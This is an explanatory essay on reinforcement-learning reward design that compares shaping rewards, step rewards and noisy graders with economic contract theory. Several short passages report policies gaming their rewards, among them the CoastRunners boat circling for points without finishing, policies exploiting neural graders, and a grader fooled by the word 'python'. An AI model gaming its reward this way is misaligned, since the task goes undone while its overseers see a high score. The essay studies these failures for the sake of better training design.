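Suppose the robot has to go from room A through B and C to the delivery point, which takes three moves. Delivery earns 10. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6, the potential is 0 once the attempt is over, and γ is 1.

| Move | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
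| B to C | 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| C to delivery | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Whole attempt | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The potential of each room along the way is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes. With γ at 0.9, the bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. Discounted to the start, they are worth 2.7, 2.16 and −4.86, which also add up to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an attempt with N moves:

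total with bonuses = total without bonuses + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The policy cannot change the first state, so if the potential of the last state is always zero, the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

The bonuses work like an advance on final pay. The robot gets 3 for reaching B and another 3 for reaching C, and the designer deducts these 6 from the 10 for delivery. If the robot drops the parcel in C and the attempt ends there, the designer takes back the 6, which leaves the robot with nothing. An employer can't always recover an advance, since a worker who fails may have already spent it. A training program can always take back a reward by assigning a negative one.

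An advance that adds nothing to the total is still useful because it arrives early. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates of how good each action is. The bonuses therefore give the learner a head start, or poor initial estimates if the designer's potentials are poor, without changing the best policy.

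The designer must recover the whole advance when an attempt ends. In an example from Grześ, an attempt can end in one of two states. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If the designer leaves these potentials in place and γ is 1, the agent earns 1,000 for reaching the worthless state and only 110 for reaching the good one. The same problem can arise whenever a training program cuts off an attempt after a fixed number of steps, so the potential has to be zero wherever the attempt stops.

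Ng and colleagues also note that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the linear model of pay, by contrast, doubling the piece rate doubles the agent's effort, because the agent weighs pay against the cost of effort. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward affects the best policy only if the designer adds something to weigh the reward against, such as a penalty for length.

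### When circling pays better than finishing

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 3 for each move from A to B or from B to C, and deducts nothing for moving back or for finishing. The robot can then collect 3 repeatedly by going back and forth between B and C. The table shows the discounted totals with γ at 0.9.

| Reward | Deliver directly | Go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
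| Delivery only | 8.1 | 0 |
| Delivery plus 3 for each move forward | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Delivery plus potential-based bonus | 8.1 | 0 |

With the ordinary bonus, the best policy never delivers the parcel. A builder paid for every wall put up, with no deduction for walls knocked down, would have a similar incentive never to finish.

OpenAI saw a policy do this in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show how a shaping reward that is not potential-based can change the best policy.

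*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have nevertheless relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. An engineer who knows that a robot can't go in circles, or who watches for it, may be safe with a simple bonus. A designer may also want to change the best policy, for example to make a robot move smoothly as well as quickly.

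### Which step rewards keep the best actions

Process rewards rarely have the form of a potential difference. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a condition under which maximising them is still safe. At every point in a task, every action that leads to the highest total process reward from then on must also be best for the final outcome. If a worse action leads to more process reward than the best ones, a policy that maximises process reward will choose it, and if they tie, the policy may choose it.

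The condition applies to totals rather than to single scores. In an invented example, a coding agent can either test a program to find a fault or start rewriting it at once:

| Action | Score for this step | Scores for later steps | Total | Chance of a working program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 80% |
| Rewrite at once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% |

An agent that maximises the total will test first, which is also best for the outcome, while one that gets credit only for the current step will rewrite. If the designer counts later scores at a fraction of their value, testing first gives the higher total when that fraction is above one half.

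The totals can differ from the chances of success without changing the order of the actions. Wu and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if every total is off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. Here the gap is 0.3, so each total must be off by less than 0.15, and both are off by 0.1.

The researchers tested the condition on small tasks in which a model has to identify a hidden target. The model can call tools that give uncertain clues, but each call carries a penalty, and the model decides when to answer. The researchers could calculate the best policy exactly. Models trained on the outcome behaved most like that policy, while models trained on immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks only one clue ahead. A potential-based process reward kept the model close to the best policy.

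The researchers then varied how much credit an action received for later progress. The trained models switched from the short-sighted rule to the best policy when later progress counted for somewhere between 50% and 70% of its value. The process reward stopped favouring wrong actions in the test situations somewhere between 90% and 95%, and further credit hardly changed the models' behaviour. These experiments used hand-written scoring rules, so they don't show how often a learned judge would meet the condition.

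In Baker's model of distortion, an imperfect measure loses some of the surplus whenever it points in a slightly different direction from the principal's payoff. The agent chooses how much costly effort to put into each task, so the size of each reward matters. By contrast, a policy without such costs only has to pick the right action, so a process reward that meets the ordering condition can be quite wrong about how much better one action is than another and still do no harm. This holds for a policy that fully maximises its reward, but during training the sizes of the rewards can still affect what a policy learns first.

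### Rewarding the result when the best method is unknown

In Prendergast's example, a construction company pays its manager in Armenia for profit because it doesn't know which actions will work there. Similarly, a designer who can check an answer but doesn't know the best way to find it has reason to reward the answer. Rewarding a familiar method would push the policy toward that method even when another works better.

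The company DeepSeek relied on this argument when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The company did not constrain the reasoning further because it suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model tried. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and explore other approaches, although no one had rewarded these habits directly.

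The result shows that an outcome reward was enough for this model, but well-chosen step rewards might have done as well or better. DeepSeek had a second reason to avoid step rewards, because it had found that policies learn to exploit neural networks that judge answers or steps.

For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company did reward one feature of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed languages, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The company knew it wanted reasoning in the intended language and accepted the lower performance to get it.

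The manager in Armenia could see which projects were promising before choosing one, but a policy may start without that knowledge and acquire it by making many attempts. Outcome rewards can therefore lead the policy to methods that neither it nor the designer knew at the start, provided it succeeds at least occasionally. An output contract could do the same for a worker only if the worker had time to experiment.

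### Policies that never succeed

DeepSeek used a training method that compares several answers to the same question, 16 in its case. It gives each answer a score, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

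If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail 44% of the time. That rises to 85% at a success rate of 1%, and to 98% at 0.1%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a question without a correct attempt contributes nothing under any of four training methods, including its own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model.

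The New York pupils in Fryer's experiment were in a similar position, since they wanted the money offered for better scores but did not know how to improve. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found that rewarding useful steps can also fail, though it seems an obvious remedy in both cases.

Researchers gave a small language model a map with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long, and asked it for the path to a given endpoint. The model never found it. They then tried three methods meant to help with hard problems, two of which reward individual steps, but all three failed.

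Both step-based methods judge a step by whether it makes later success more likely. One estimates this by letting the model finish the task many times from the same point. If the model never succeeds from any point, every step scores zero. The other method can use a different model to finish the task, and Prakash and Buvanesh tried two that solved it about 65% and 85% of the time. At least roughly half of the steps then received a non-zero score, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the model being trained for their success to be a useful guide. On an easier map, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time, all the methods worked, and one of the step-based methods needed fewer rounds of training than the plain outcome reward.

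When easier maps with five paths of five points each were mixed in and the outcome reward was kept, the model learned to solve the easier maps and then the hard ones. But it learned to check two paths and stop when the easier maps had only two paths, and to look up the answer without searching when their paths had only two points. The designer therefore still needs some knowledge of the task, though it may be enough to know which easier problems require the same skill. Prakash and Buvanesh left out another common remedy, training the model on worked solutions first.

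### Reward design as a contract problem

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who wants to influence an agent with its own goals. For example, a navigation app might offer drivers coupons to use quieter roads. The principal can add bonuses to certain actions, but no bonus can be negative and their total must stay within a budget. The agent then maximises its own reward plus the bonuses.

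In one of their examples, the agent can choose among these routes:

| Route | Worth to agent | Worth to principal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
| Principal's favourite | 6 | 5 |

Without a bonus, the agent takes its favourite route. A bonus of 1 makes the compromise equally attractive, and the agent chooses it because the model assumes that ties are settled in the principal's favour. The principal then gets 3.5 instead of 2. Getting the agent to take her own favourite route would require a bonus of 2, which exceeds her budget of 1.

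With many such choices, deciding where to spend the budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast approximate methods for two classes of tasks. They add bonuses to change what the agent does, which is the opposite of the aim of potential-based shaping. The principal can't take a bonus back, so she faces the same limit as an employer whose workers have no money to repay an advance.

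Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They describe alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The provider first chooses a reward, and the model then maximises it minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Designers use this penalty to keep the model's language fluent. The chance of each response after the adjustment is proportional to:

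original chance × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the provider uses the user's values as rewards, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. The provider does better by exaggerating the user's preference. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the user's average to 1.69.

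Contract theory helps explain why. The penalty corresponds to the agent's cost of effort. A principal whose agent can refuse has to cover that cost, so with a risk-neutral agent she does best to pass on the true value of the work, a piece rate of 1. Passing on the user's true values would also be best for Wang and colleagues' provider if it subtracted the penalty from the user's benefit. But the model cannot refuse and the provider's objective leaves the penalty out, so nothing in that objective discourages stronger incentives. Wang and colleagues therefore limit rewards to a range from 0 to a maximum, because pushing a model too far from its original behaviour can lead to reward hacking and incoherent text.

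They prove that the best reward within that range is all or nothing. Responses that the user values above a threshold get the maximum, and the rest get zero. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving, which is 1.69 in the example. In practice, the researchers smooth the jump at the threshold, because otherwise a tiny difference between two responses could give one the maximum and the other zero.

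They tested the smoothed version by using it to steer models as they wrote, without retraining. Average reward was higher than with ordinary steering in all four settings. In one, it rose from 3.23 to 3.33, compared with 2.76 for the unsteered model. The same reward model guided and graded the text, which could favour the method. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the responses and rated the new method's as equal to or better than those from ordinary steering about 67% of the time. That figure counts ties in the new method's favour, so it suggests a modest improvement.

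## What noise costs a learner that does not mind risk

Suppose one strategy always earns a policy a reward of 0.60, while another earns 1 with a probability of 61% and nothing otherwise. A risk-averse worker would probably take the certain 0.60. Standard training maximises expected reward, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out for language models, so it favours the gamble, which has an expected reward of 0.61. In the linear model of pay, this amounts to setting risk aversion to zero, which removes the risk premium and therefore the economists' first reason to pay for inputs.

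A designer can restore risk aversion by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. With a multiple of 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.586 and the safe strategy scores higher. This might suit a robot that works near people. But the penalty reflects the designer's dislike of bad results, and nobody has to compensate the policy for them.

Noise is still a problem for a learner that does not mind risk, because training has to estimate, from a limited number of attempts, which changes to the policy would raise the expected reward. Luck makes those estimates unreliable, and improving them takes more attempts and therefore more computing time.

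### Telling 50% from 52%

Suppose two strategies succeed 50% and 52% of the time, and the designer sees only whether each attempt passes or fails. A standard formula gives the number of trials of each strategy needed to tell them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 9,800 trials of each strategy. If the success rates were 50% and 60%, fewer than 400 would be enough. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it quadruples the number of trials. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses a similar choice between two actions to show that no learning method can avoid this scaling.

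A training program adjusts the policy slightly after every batch, without a significance test, and relies on the errors to average out. With 16 attempts at each strategy, the better one has more successes about 47% of the time, the worse one about 39%, and otherwise they tie, so many updates go in the wrong direction. With 1,000 attempts at each, the worse strategy still has more successes about 18% of the time.

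Grading mistakes further increase the number of trials needed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader by a single number, J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Random mistakes multiply the average gap between any two strategies by J. A grader that reverses 10% of its verdicts has a J of 0.8, which raises the 9,800 trials to about 15,300. One that reverses 40% has a J of 0.2 and requires about 245,000. In the paper's model, grading mistakes slow training but don't change the accuracy it eventually reaches, as long as J is above zero. When J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

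Experiments support this only in part. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the theory doesn't predict.

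Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger do much more damage. In another study in the survey, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Economists would call this distortion rather than noise, and more attempts make it worse.

### Which step deserves the credit

In a long task, a single result is the feedback on many decisions. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), outcome rewards become sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

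The harm from noise can grow quickly, as in an invented example where two strategies differ only in one early step. One strategy gets this step right 75% of the time and the other 78%. An attempt succeeds only if this step is right and the rest of the task also goes well.

| Chance that the rest goes well | Overall success rates | Trials of each, judged by outcome | Trials of each, judged by the step |
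|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 7.5% and 7.8% | 123,000 | 3,100 |

Later events in the task are noise when the designer is evaluating the early step. A reliable check on that step removes the noise, provided the designer knows it is the step that matters.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes the related point that a pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, while an attempt at a hard reasoning problem may take more than 10,000 tokens. On tasks that take a million tokens, the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. The result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half of the time; at a success rate of 1%, it carries an average of 0.08 bits. The essay acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and one bit about success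 may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web page.

### Less variance, sometimes at the price of bias

The simplest training method, REINFORCE, makes each attempted answer more likely in proportion to its reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, a correct answer becomes more likely and a wrong one causes no change. Designers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for that question, so that wrong answers become less likely too. When a policy chooses between two equally likely strategies, subtracting the average reward removes about half of the variance in the updates at a success rate of 50% and about 90% at a success rate of 90%.

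A baseline subtracts the luck of drawing an easy question, much as Holmström's principal subtracted the effect of the weather from a farmer's results. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the answer being graded. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this condition biases the updates and can lead training to a worse policy. Biased updates are wrong on average, so extra attempts don't correct them.

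DeepSeek's method, GRPO, uses the group's average reward as the baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value function, which is the expected reward from each point onwards. *BASIS* (2026) points out that both approaches need extra computing.

A critic can also make predictions partway through an attempt. If the predicted chance of success rises from 40% to 70% after a step, the training program can credit that step with 0.3 without waiting to see how the attempt ends. Luck in later steps then doesn't affect the credit, but the credit will be wrong if the critic's predictions are wrong.

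Designers can combine the two kinds of credit. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in results comes from the chosen action and how much from what happened afterwards. It gives step-level credit more weight when the action's share is larger. Holmström's precision weights similarly give a noisier measure less influence on pay.

It also matters whether a step earns the predicted chance of success or the change in it. Suppose a coding agent can patch a program or redesign it, and the designer scores each step by letting an older policy finish the job. The older policy always patches, which works 60% of the time. Only the agent in training can complete a redesign.

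| | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Total if steps earn the score | Total if steps earn the change | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 60% |
| Redesign | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 100% |

The first change is measured from 0.6, the older policy's chance of success before the first step. Rewarding the agent for these changes leads it to redesign, which is the right choice, whereas rewarding it for the scores leads it to patch. More generally, Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what a reference policy would do, keeps the best policy the same, whatever the reference policy. Rewarding the predicted success itself can make a much worse policy look best.

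### A theorem about outcomes and steps

Jia and colleagues proved that when a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, learning from only the total reward is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for every step, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, H. Recording only the total may therefore require more attempts, but the increase is at most a polynomial factor. A polynomial such as H³ can be large, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ᴴ.

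Their method turns totals into step rewards:

1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a model that gives every step a reward, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total.
3. Use this model to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any method that requires step rewards.

With high probability, the error in any policy's estimated total reward is at most a constant times:

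H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ N)

N is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one of the candidate models is correct.

C measures how well the recorded data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state to how often the recorded policy did. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, and the recorded drivers turned left or right at random at each one. A policy that always turns left takes each left turn twice as often as they did, so C is 2, but it drives the all-left route about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues showed that C is enough, even though the data give rewards only for whole routes and a simple analysis would therefore depend on the whole-route ratio.

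The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. The fitted model might overrate the first half of every route by 0.3, underrate the second half by 0.3, and still match all the totals. A new policy might then combine halves whose errors don't cancel.

A town with two roads in and two roads out, and data that include all four combinations, shows why this rarely happens. If the model overrates one road in by 0.3 and rates the other correctly, no errors on the roads out can make all four totals correct. The totals are all correct only if both roads in have the same error and both roads out have the opposite error, so that the errors cancel on any route through the town. This argument relies on the Markov property, which here means that what happens after the town doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

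States where the errors vary must therefore be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often as they appear there. Adding up this risk over H steps gives a bound that is polynomial in H, whereas comparing whole routes can give one that is exponential in H.

An experiment also suggests that outcomes contain information about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final verdict on someone else's work also became better at finding the first wrong step. They improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on agent tasks and by more in mathematics.

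### Why step rewards can still save a lot

In the theorem's bound, ten times as many steps can require a thousand times as many attempts. The true requirement may be much lower, but even modest polynomial growth matters to whoever pays for the computing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for checking chains of n steps, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This result is compatible with the theorem.

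The theorem also fits language models badly. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, so only one route leads to each state. Jia and colleagues note that in this setting C becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole routes, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

The theorem also leaves out exploration. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data. They found a similar near-equivalence when good coverage is possible, but also a family of two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially in d, the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts in these tasks grows only with the square of d.

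Finally, Jia and colleagues' main result assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, which gives the learner more information than a thumbs up or down. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) models an evaluator whose chance of giving a thumbs up rises with a segment's total reward along an S-shaped curve. If the total falls from 2 to 1, the chance drops from 88% to 73%, which a learner can notice. If it falls from 10 to 9, the chance stays above 99.9%. Splitting a long task into more segments therefore speeds up learning exponentially when evaluators give a thumbs up or down, but hardly helps when they report the total as a number.

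### Measured savings

Step rewards can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs but still waste computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares them with outcome rewards on small language models. Relative to outcome rewards, one step-based reward made each update 1.56 times as efficient but each generated token only 0.145 times as efficient, which implies that an update used about 11 times as many tokens. With equal token budgets, three versions of this reward reached accuracies of 26% to 34%, compared with 41% for outcome rewards. Rewarding changes in a critic's predictions of success was 1.36 times as efficient per token as outcome rewards. These efficiencies are from the start of training and may not hold throughout.

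Much larger savings are possible when a good teacher already exists. Thinking Machines first trained a model on outcomes, then used it to grade every token written by a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computing. The company also cites figures from the Qwen3 developers. Their model scored 67.6% on the 2024 AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours of training on outcomes, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of training on a teacher's grades.

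These savings do not include the resources needed to train the teacher. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the teacher had already learned the method it passed on through outcome rewards. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend this combination, using outcome rewards for models that can explore and token-level feedback to transfer what they find to smaller ones. Prendergast's construction company could likewise switch to paying for specific actions in Armenia once it had learned what works there.

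Step rewards can also help without a stronger teacher. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), agents that received them learned faster than the baselines and performed better in the end. Rewards for individual tokens worked less well than rewards for whole steps, so finer feedback isn't always better.

### How a sample cost differs from a risk premium

In the linear model, the principal has to pay the worker extra for bearing the risk that noise creates. Training a policy involves no such risk to compensate, but the designer has to run more attempts because of the noise.

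The two costs also scale differently. In the earlier example of output pay, the risk premium was £12,500 per doctor per year, so a health service with 1,000 such doctors would pay £12.5 million every year. A designer pays only once to find the better strategy. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, 9,800 trials of each of two strategies cost about $3,900, or 0.4 cents per use if people then use the policy a million times. Averaging can lower both costs, because a doctor's average results vary less with more patients and a larger batch gives a more reliable update. It does not reduce errors that affect every patient or every attempt in the same way.

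The risk premium lowered the best piece rate from 1 to 0.5, and so halved the doctor's effort, even though both sides knew exactly what effort was worth. The most important difference for the learner is that noise doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward and, in principle, only makes that policy take longer to find.

In practice, noise may also affect the performance that training finally reaches. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure separately how fast a training method improves and what ceiling it approaches. Many design choices mainly affected speed, but training with larger batches, which average out more noise, improved more slowly at first and then reached a higher ceiling. One possible explanation is that a policy seldom returns to a good strategy that did badly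 in its first few attempts. Rad and colleagues' model tracks average behaviour, so it can't capture the effect of such early bad luck.

A closer economic parallel is a company that tries two sales methods and needs enough customers to learn which is better. Step checks are then worth paying for if they cost less than the attempts they save. In the first row of the earlier table, each check saves attempts worth about 43 cents. In the second row, where the rest of the task usually fails, each check is worth about $7.70. Both figures assume the checker is always right.

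## Steps that can be seen but not judged

A step checker can only be right if someone knows which steps are good. The standard economic model assumes that someone does. In the first example, the health service could not see how many hours the doctor spent on follow-up, but it knew that 30 was the right number. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer can see every action, because the training program records every word a model writes and every command an agent runs. But even after reading the whole record, the designer may not know whether the fortieth step of a proof was good.

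Economists have also studied effort that a principal can see and judge but cannot prove to a court. The senior partner who knows which colleague listens to patients is in this position. Lincoln Electric dealt with the problem by paying bonuses based on supervisors' judgement. A designer doesn't need a court, because she can turn any judgement into a reward. She struggles to make the judgement in the first place, a problem that two other economic theories address more closely.

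### Services the buyer cannot judge

A car owner may watch a mechanic replace the engine and still not know whether the car needed a new one. Economists call such services credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Patients who can judge a surgeon's advice apparently get fewer operations.

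In their model, the customer has either a minor or a major problem, and only the expert can tell which. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic £100 and a new engine £500. The new engine fixes any fault, while the small repair fixes only minor ones, which make up 70% of cases.

| What the customer can verify | What the mechanic is tempted to do | Prices that remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|
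| Which repair the mechanic did | Sell whichever repair earns more | The same profit on both, such as £150 and £550 |
| Whether the car works | Do the small repair and bill for an engine | One price for any repair that works |
| Neither | Always do the small repair | None |

If the mechanic earned £100 on an engine and £50 on a small repair, every car would get a new engine, wasting £280 on average. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either kind of verification is enough for honest and efficient service if customers are alike and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. Without either kind, service is never efficient, and the market may disappear.

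The first row corresponds to paying for inputs and the second to paying for outputs. The first solution transfers poorly to machine learning. Equal profits only remove the mechanic's reason to choose the wrong repair, and the model assumes that an indifferent expert will choose the right one. A policy that earned the same reward for every step would learn nothing from that reward. The second solution transfers better. A mechanic who gets one price for a working car will choose the cheapest repair that works, and an outcome reward with a length penalty gives a policy a similar incentive.

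### When watching makes an agent conform

Watching an agent's actions can even make them worse. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows this for an expert who wants to appear capable. In an adaptation of his numerical example, a fund manager chooses between shares and bonds, each of which does better half of the time. Half of all managers are capable. A capable manager's hunch is always right when shares are about to do better, but right only half of the time when bonds are. Other managers' hunches are right half of the time in both cases. Managers don't know whether they are capable, and they care only about how capable the investor thinks they are.

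Suppose that all managers follow their hunches and the investor sees both what they bought and how it turned out. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| Manager bought | What did better | Chance that the manager is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 67% |
| Shares | Bonds | 50% |
| Bonds | Shares | 0% |
| Bonds | Bonds | 50% |

Buying shares is never worse for the manager's reputation and is sometimes much better, so a manager whose hunch favours bonds will buy shares anyway. In the end, all managers make the same choice, which is right only 50% of the time, and the investor learns nothing about who is capable.

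Now suppose the investor sees only whether the choice was right. The investor then puts the chance that the manager is capable at 60% after a right choice and 33% after a wrong one. Because the manager wants to be right, he or she follows the hunch and succeeds 62.5% of the time. The investor gets better decisions and learns something about the manager.

Holmström's proof that additional information does no harm assumes a contract that ties pay to what the principal observes. Prat's principal can't write such a contract, so the proof doesn't apply here. Watching can also help the investor in Prat's model. If capable managers' hunches were right at least 75% of the time when bonds were about to do better, managers would follow their hunches even with the investor watching, and seeing their choices would help the investor identify the capable ones.

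Prat also shows that a principal who is more likely to learn the results can watch the actions more with less risk of encouraging conformity, because the agent's fear of failure discourages it. As possible evidence, he points to research in which pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension sponsors question managers about their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. Fox and Van Weelden's later reply, *Costly transparency*, shows that observing the results can also hurt the principal when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

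Step rewards can produce similar conformity in a policy, even though career concerns do not apply to it. If a judge gives high scores to steps that look like what a good solver would normally do, training makes those steps more likely, even on problems where an unusual step would work better. Prat's remedy is for the principal to commit to not seeing the action. In training, this means rewarding only the outcome, which is possible only when the designer can check it.

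### How a model learns to score steps

Designers who want to reward steps often train a second model, called a process reward model, to score them. It learns from examples of good and bad steps, which can come from human annotators or automatic trials.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators problems, each with a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the model's first major mistake. This could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

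The automatic method uses rollouts, in which a model repeatedly finishes a solution from a given step. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer. This requires a known answer but no annotators, and it can mislabel steps. If a step contains an error that the model repairs in 10% of rollouts, the step has a 57% chance of being counted as correct after eight rollouts. On problems that the model never solves, every step counts as incorrect, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment.

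The two methods measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes whether a step is correct in itself from how much it is expected to contribute to the final answer, and notes that a logically correct step may not make a correct answer more likely. The designer also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) explains that most programs split the text at line breaks or similar markers, which often don't match the steps in the reasoning. Scoring every line adds noise, while scoring large blocks gives less detailed feedback.

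### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues tested whether feedback on steps gives better results than feedback on answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on primary-school word problems, then measured the share of answers that were wrong and the share of right answers in which annotators found at least one wrong step.

| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
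|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on final answers produced almost as many right answers, and it required only one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly worked out that he uses 12 masks in two days, but in its reasoning it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

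The figures for faulty steps are imprecise because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

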